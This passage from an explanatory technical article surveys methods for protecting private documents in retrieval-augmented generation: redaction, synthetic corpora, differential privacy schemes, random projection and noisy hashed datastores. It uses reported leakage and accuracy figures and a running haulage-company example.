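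The tests used conversations between patients and doctors (ChatDoctor) and questions about the Enron emails (EnronQA). The table shows the share of a question's search results that are lost after the change, across three embedding models and searches for one, five or ten documents. The leakage rate reflects how many private details an extraction attack recovered from the answers.

| Treatment of the corpus | Results lost, ChatDoctor | Results lost, EnronQA | Leakage, ChatDoctor | Leakage, EnronQA |
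|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Redacting every detail found | 43–58% | 22–64% | not reported | not reported |
| Replacing details at random | 49–65% | 15–55% | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 73–90% | 34–65% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Redacting selected details | 19–39% | 6–34% | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The paper's summary puts the loss of search results below 35 percent, and the survey by Liu and colleagues repeats this figure as the loss from redacting details. The figure applies only to selective redaction, and one of the 18 measurements exceeds it, at 39 percent. With full redaction, the loss reaches 64 percent. Redaction also made answers worse. With one embedding model, the ROUGE-L score of answers about the emails fell from 0.69 to 0.45 with selective redaction and to 0.27 with full redaction.

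Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker still gets about half as much from selectively redacted emails as from the originals, and about three quarters as much from selectively redacted medical conversations. They describe the privacy of selective redaction as comparable to that of full redaction, but they report no leakage rate for full redaction.

A company can instead redact the finished answer. In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared redaction at the two stages on 300 news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They asked the assistant to list the private details in each document. A language model then scored how much of the original information remained, from 0 (none) to 100 (all).

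| Method | News: before indexing / in the answer | Emails: before / in the answer | Judgments: before / in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting details | 8 / 23 | 31 / 38 | 40 / 57 |
| Replacing them with labels | 36 / 29 | 48 / 43 | 59 / 67 |
| Replacing them with invented ones | 14 / 11 | 30 / 18 | 34 / 26 |

Neither position was always better. The high scores for labels may be partly an artefact, because the scoring model was instructed to count placeholders as private details. The judgments kept the most private information under every method, probably because they describe people's circumstances at length.

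Summaries stayed much closer to the originals when redaction came after the summary was written rather than before the documents were indexed. With deletion, the ROUGE-L overlap was 0.93 to 0.96 for the first approach and 0.33 to 0.50 for the second. This is partly because deleting a few words from a finished summary leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the model writes a new summary when given a redacted document. The test also fetched each document by its identifier, so redaction could not impair retrieval as it did for Zhu and colleagues. Redacting only the answers leaves every name in the corpus, where an intruder or the host can read it.

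### Corpora of invented documents

A more radical step is to replace the corpus with documents written by a language model, as Shenglai Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2025. In their method, one model writes a replacement for each document from a limited part of its content. Another model checks the replacement for remaining private information so that the first can rewrite the text. If this works, anyone who steals the corpus gets no real patient records.

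A replacement has to keep the facts that make the document useful, but some of those facts are private, and a language model cannot reliably identify the private ones. For instance, a paraphrase of the supplements conversation kept the advice about folic acid and a personal detail, the patient's age, but dropped the products he had asked about.

Synthetic text can also copy its source. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, cite work by Yunpeng Zhao and Jie Zhang, who found that synthetic data alone does not fully prevent memorisation or leakage. Zhu and colleagues warn that the model may instead invent facts. If a synthetic haulage contract gives two months' notice instead of three, the purchasing department will act on a false term, and checking for such errors means going back to the original contract.

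### What differential privacy promises

Redacted and synthetic corpora come with no guarantee about what an attacker can still work out. Differential privacy gives one, by comparing two corpora $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A system $M$ that uses randomness in its answers is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

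$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any answer. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If $\delta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no answer is more than 1.11 times as likely with the driver's file in the corpus as without it, so including the file does the driver almost no harm.

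The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker's odds that the record is in the corpus can rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts with an estimate of 1 percent can therefore reach at most 2.7 percent if epsilon is 1, and 99.6 percent if epsilon is 10.

The definition of a record matters as much as epsilon. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects single documents. If the driver appears in a personnel file, a complaint and 18 emails, an epsilon of 1 per document guarantees only an epsilon of 20 for all 20 documents together. To protect the driver as a person, the company would have to know which documents concern whom and treat each person's documents as one record. Protecting single words is weaker still. In the case study by Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, a method that randomly replaces each word, with an epsilon of 1 per word,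 left a leakage score of 71 on the court judgments.

### Voting on the next word

Tatsuki Koga and colleagues published a differentially private method for RAG in 2024. Suppose someone asks how much notice the company's haulage contracts usually require, and the search returns 30 contracts. The system splits them into separate parts, in this case one contract each. The language model reads the question with each part separately and predicts the next token of the answer, and each prediction counts as one vote. Perhaps 21 votes are for "three", six for "six" and three for "two". The system adds random noise to the vote counts and releases the token with the highest resulting count. It then appends that token to the answer and repeats the process for the next one.

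Each contract is in only one part, so it can change only one vote, and the noise hides the change. With one standard kind of noise, a token $t$ with $n_t$ votes wins with probability

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon n_t/2}}{\sum_u e^{\varepsilon n_u/2}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With an epsilon of 1, "three" has a weight of $e^{10.5}$, or about 36,000. A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, and each one without a vote has a weight of 1. Together they outweigh "three", which wins only 42 percent of the time. With an epsilon of 2, it wins more than 99.9 percent of the time.

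But the company pays for every token it releases, because under the basic rule of composition the epsilons add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\sum_j \varepsilon_j$$

Ten tokens at an epsilon of 2 each add up to a total epsilon of 20. Koga and colleagues avoid much of this privacy loss by using the model's own next token wherever the documents would not change it, so they use the budget mainly on tokens that the documents do change. The method is also slow, since the model has to run once for each part of the retrieved documents to produce one token. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an answer took 259 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for ordinary RAG.

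### Retiring documents that have used up their budget

An assistant answers more than one question, and the epsilons of its answers add up. If each answer has an epsilon of 10, a hundred answers have a total of 1,000. Wu and colleagues found that repeating Koga and colleagues' method for each question needed a total epsilon above 1,000 to match the quality their own system reached at 10.

MURAG saves privacy budget by tracking it separately for each document. An answer about notice periods reveals nothing about a document that played no part in it, so it should not use up that document's budget. The system sets a minimum similarity in advance. For each question, it considers only documents that reach this minimum and have enough budget left. It deducts budget from all of them, passes the closest ones to the voting method, and stops using any document without enough budget for another question.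 The minimum has to be fixed because a document's remaining budget must depend only on its own similarity to the questions. If the system took the 50 closest documents instead, removing one would let another in and change that document's budget too.

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues asked 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge question sets, with Wikipedia as the corpus. Each document could be used for only one question. With a total epsilon of 10, the assistant answered better in most cases than the same language model without retrieval. This result depended on the questions being largely unrelated, since most documents were relevant to only one or two of them.

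When questions overlap, a fixed minimum similarity wastes documents, because many documents on a popular subject exceed it at once. A second version chooses a cutoff for each question. It sorts the documents into bands by similarity and, starting with the most similar band, adds up noisy counts of the documents until it has about enough. On linked questions about the same people and places, the share of selected documents that were among the 50 best rose from 18 to 41 percent. Allowing each document to be used for five questions also improved the answers, but it multiplied the total epsilon by five.

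Retirement would be a serious handicap for the company in the example. The first question about the haulage contract might retire it, and the next employee to ask would get an answer from other documents or from the model's general knowledge. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if someone repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest storing and reusing earlier answers, which causes no further privacy loss because those answers are already protected. This doesn't help with a new question about the same contract.

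Wu and colleagues also tested a synthetic corpus with a differential privacy guarantee. A language model invents documents on the relevant subjects, and the method gradually makes the synthetic corpus resemble the private one. At an epsilon of 200, the answers were often worse than with no retrieval. In one test, raising epsilon from 10 to 200 made the synthetic corpus statistically more similar to the private one but made the answers less accurate. A synthetic corpus can contain realistic haulage contracts without including the terms of any the company has signed.

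### How much protection an epsilon of 10 gives

An epsilon of 10 allows an answer to be about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely with a document as without it, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. The usual defence is that real attackers fall far short of the worst case. A well-known guide to differential privacy in machine learning, by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), treats values up to 10 as reasonable for that reason.

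Wu and colleagues support this with a test on medical conversations. They used the membership attack by Naseh and colleagues, which uses 30 questions per document. Its AUC fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the attack was already weak without protection. The drop may also be due more to retirement than to the noise, because an attack that needs 30 answers from a document will fail at any epsilon if the document can serve only one question.

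### Releasing keywords instead of sentences

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang et al., 2026) avoids using privacy budget for each token. Its system retrieves 80 documents and has the model write a full answer from each one. It then counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word and releases the most common words. The model gets the question and these keywords, but none of the documents, and writes the final answer. A longer final answer uses no more of the privacy budget, because the model works only from information the system has already protected.

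To decide whether it can release the top $k$ words, the system measures the gap in counts between the $k$-th word and the next one. Changing one document changes one of the 80 answers, which can lower one word's count by 1 and raise another's by 1. If the gap is more than 2, this change can't affect which words are in the top $k$, so the system can release them unaltered. The gap itself depends on private documents, so the system adds noise to it before checking it. If the check fails, the model answers without any keywords.

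The gain over no retrieval was small. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score on one set of questions rose from 21.7 without retrieval to 22.6 at an epsilon of 2 and 25.2 at 8, with no reliable gain at 1. On another set, it rose from 55.1 to 56.9 at an epsilon of 5. Each privacy budget covers a single question, so a hundred questions at an epsilon of 8 could add up to an epsilon of 800.

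Tang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001, which is large for a corpus of 21 million passages. A system that published each passage with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would meet that standard while exposing about 2,100 of them. Their system does not do this, but its guarantee alone does not rule it out. They also did not test any attacks. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, six of the 118 studies likewise relied on a mathematical bound or a statistical substitute instead of measuring how much text leaked.

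### Random projection

Yao and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee is too burdensome, and that a company can stop known extraction attacks with a less burdensome method. They multiply every stored vector and each question's vector by the same secret random matrix. This can shrink a vector from 2,048 numbers to 100 while roughly preserving the angles between vectors. With 100 numbers, the typical error in a cosine similarity is at most about 0.1, so the search still finds documents on the right subject but may swap those with similar scores.

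The next table shows results for ordinary RAG under an attack that sent the same question ten times. The F1 scores measure the accuracy of normal answers.

| Corpus and model | No protection | Random projection | Voting, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | 217 items leaked | 3 items | 0 items |
| Web pages, Llama 3 8B | 358 items leaked | 23 items | 79 items |
| Court cases, Llama 3 1B | 37.9% leaked, F1 97 | 2.2%, F1 67 | 2.1%, F1 42 |
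| Court cases, Qwen3-4B | 21.3% leaked, F1 97 | 2.1%, F1 95 | 2.9%, F1 93 |

If these results hold up, projection improves privacy and takes no longer than ordinary RAG. But it is hard to see why it should work so well. The projection changes which passages the search returns, and the generator still receives those passages as plain text, so an attacker could still get private information, such as a different employee's phone number.

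Another of the paper's tests adds to the doubt about random projection. An attack that adapted its questions recovered 60 percent of its target passages from an unprotected system and 3 percent from one with projection. It also produced 30 percent of them from a model with no corpus, presumably because the model's training data included the same Wikipedia text. Hiding the corpus should not reduce recovery below that 30 percent. Until someone explains the 3 percent result, a company should treat random projection as a promising experiment.

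The paper's example also shows that the protection can mislead honest users. Asked which of two film directors was born first, the protected assistant named the right one but gave false birth dates for both. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the attacker did not learn the real dates, but a false date would be a failure for an employee who needed one from a contract.

Yao and colleagues do not test embedding inversion or attacks on the matrix. The experiments on secret rotations showed that an attacker with enough pairs of original and transformed vectors can estimate such a matrix.

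### A store that holds only noisy counts

If a task does not need text in the answer, the company can protect the whole store once and then allow unlimited questions. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (Abouelenein and Torki, 2026) does this for sorting texts into categories, such as deciding whether an incoming email is an invoice, a complaint or a job application.

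The system uses SimHash, which divides the space of embeddings with random planes. Each plane gives one bit, depending on which side of it a vector lies, so 24 planes create about 16.8 million buckets. Similar texts tend to fall into the same bucket. For each bucket, the system stores how many training examples of each category it contains, and discards the texts and their vectors. It repeats this with four independent sets of planes. One example therefore adds 1 to a single count in each of four tables, and adding noise with a scale of $4/\varepsilon$ to every count gives the differential privacy guarantee. Empty buckets get noise too, because an attacker could otherwise conclude that a text whose bucket was missing had never been in the store.

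To classify a new text, the system looks up the text's four buckets and adds their noisy counts. Across seven collections, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points at an epsilon of 5 and by 14.1 points at 0.1. Abouelenein and Torki then trained an attacker to tell members from non-members, with equal numbers of each, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Epsilon | Attack accuracy | Average loss of classification accuracy |
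|---|---|---|
| No noise | 70.2% | not reported |
| 8 | 60.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 57.2% | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 53.6% | 3.4 points |

The first row shows that hashing alone does not hide who is in the store. The paper's summary reports the 2.6-point loss alongside the attack accuracy of 53.6 percent, but the two figures come from different settings. At an epsilon of 3, the guarantee allows an attack accuracy of up to 95 percent ($e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$). The measured accuracy is far lower, either because the guarantee is loose or because a better attack exists.

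No one can use the method to learn what a contract says, because the store contains no text. Abouelenein and Torki suggest extending it to predict the next word of an answer, but that would require noisy counts for a whole vocabulary instead of at most 14 categories.

### When the answer is in a single document

Suppose somebody in HR asks for the driver's last working day, and only the personnel file contains it. Without the file, the assistant could do no better than guess one of 365 days. If $q$ is the chance of guessing correctly without the document and $p$ is the chance of a correct answer with it, differential privacy requires

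$$p\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta$$

With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible $\delta$, the assistant can answer correctly at most 0.7 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time, it needs an epsilon of at least 5.8. These limits apply to any differentially private system, because a correct answer is itself evidence that the file is in the corpus.

Under the same inequality, an epsilon of 10 can still protect long facts, though it puts no limit on leaking short ones such as the date or whether the driver is leaving. An eight-digit phone number that appears in only one document has a 1 in 100 million chance of being guessed, so the assistant can reveal it at most 0.02 percent of the time. This limit holds only if the privacy budget covers everything the attacker asks.

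Differential privacy suits questions that many documents can answer, such as what patients most often report after taking a certain drug. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a question is of this kind. "How much notice do drivers with ten years' service get?" sounds like a question about a group, but the depot may have only one such driver. The noise will then probably mask that driver's file. In the keyword system of Tang and colleagues, the check fails and the model answers from its general knowledge, perhaps in wording just as confident as if it had used the documents. The assistant could then warn the user without further loss of privacy, because the result of the check already contains noise.
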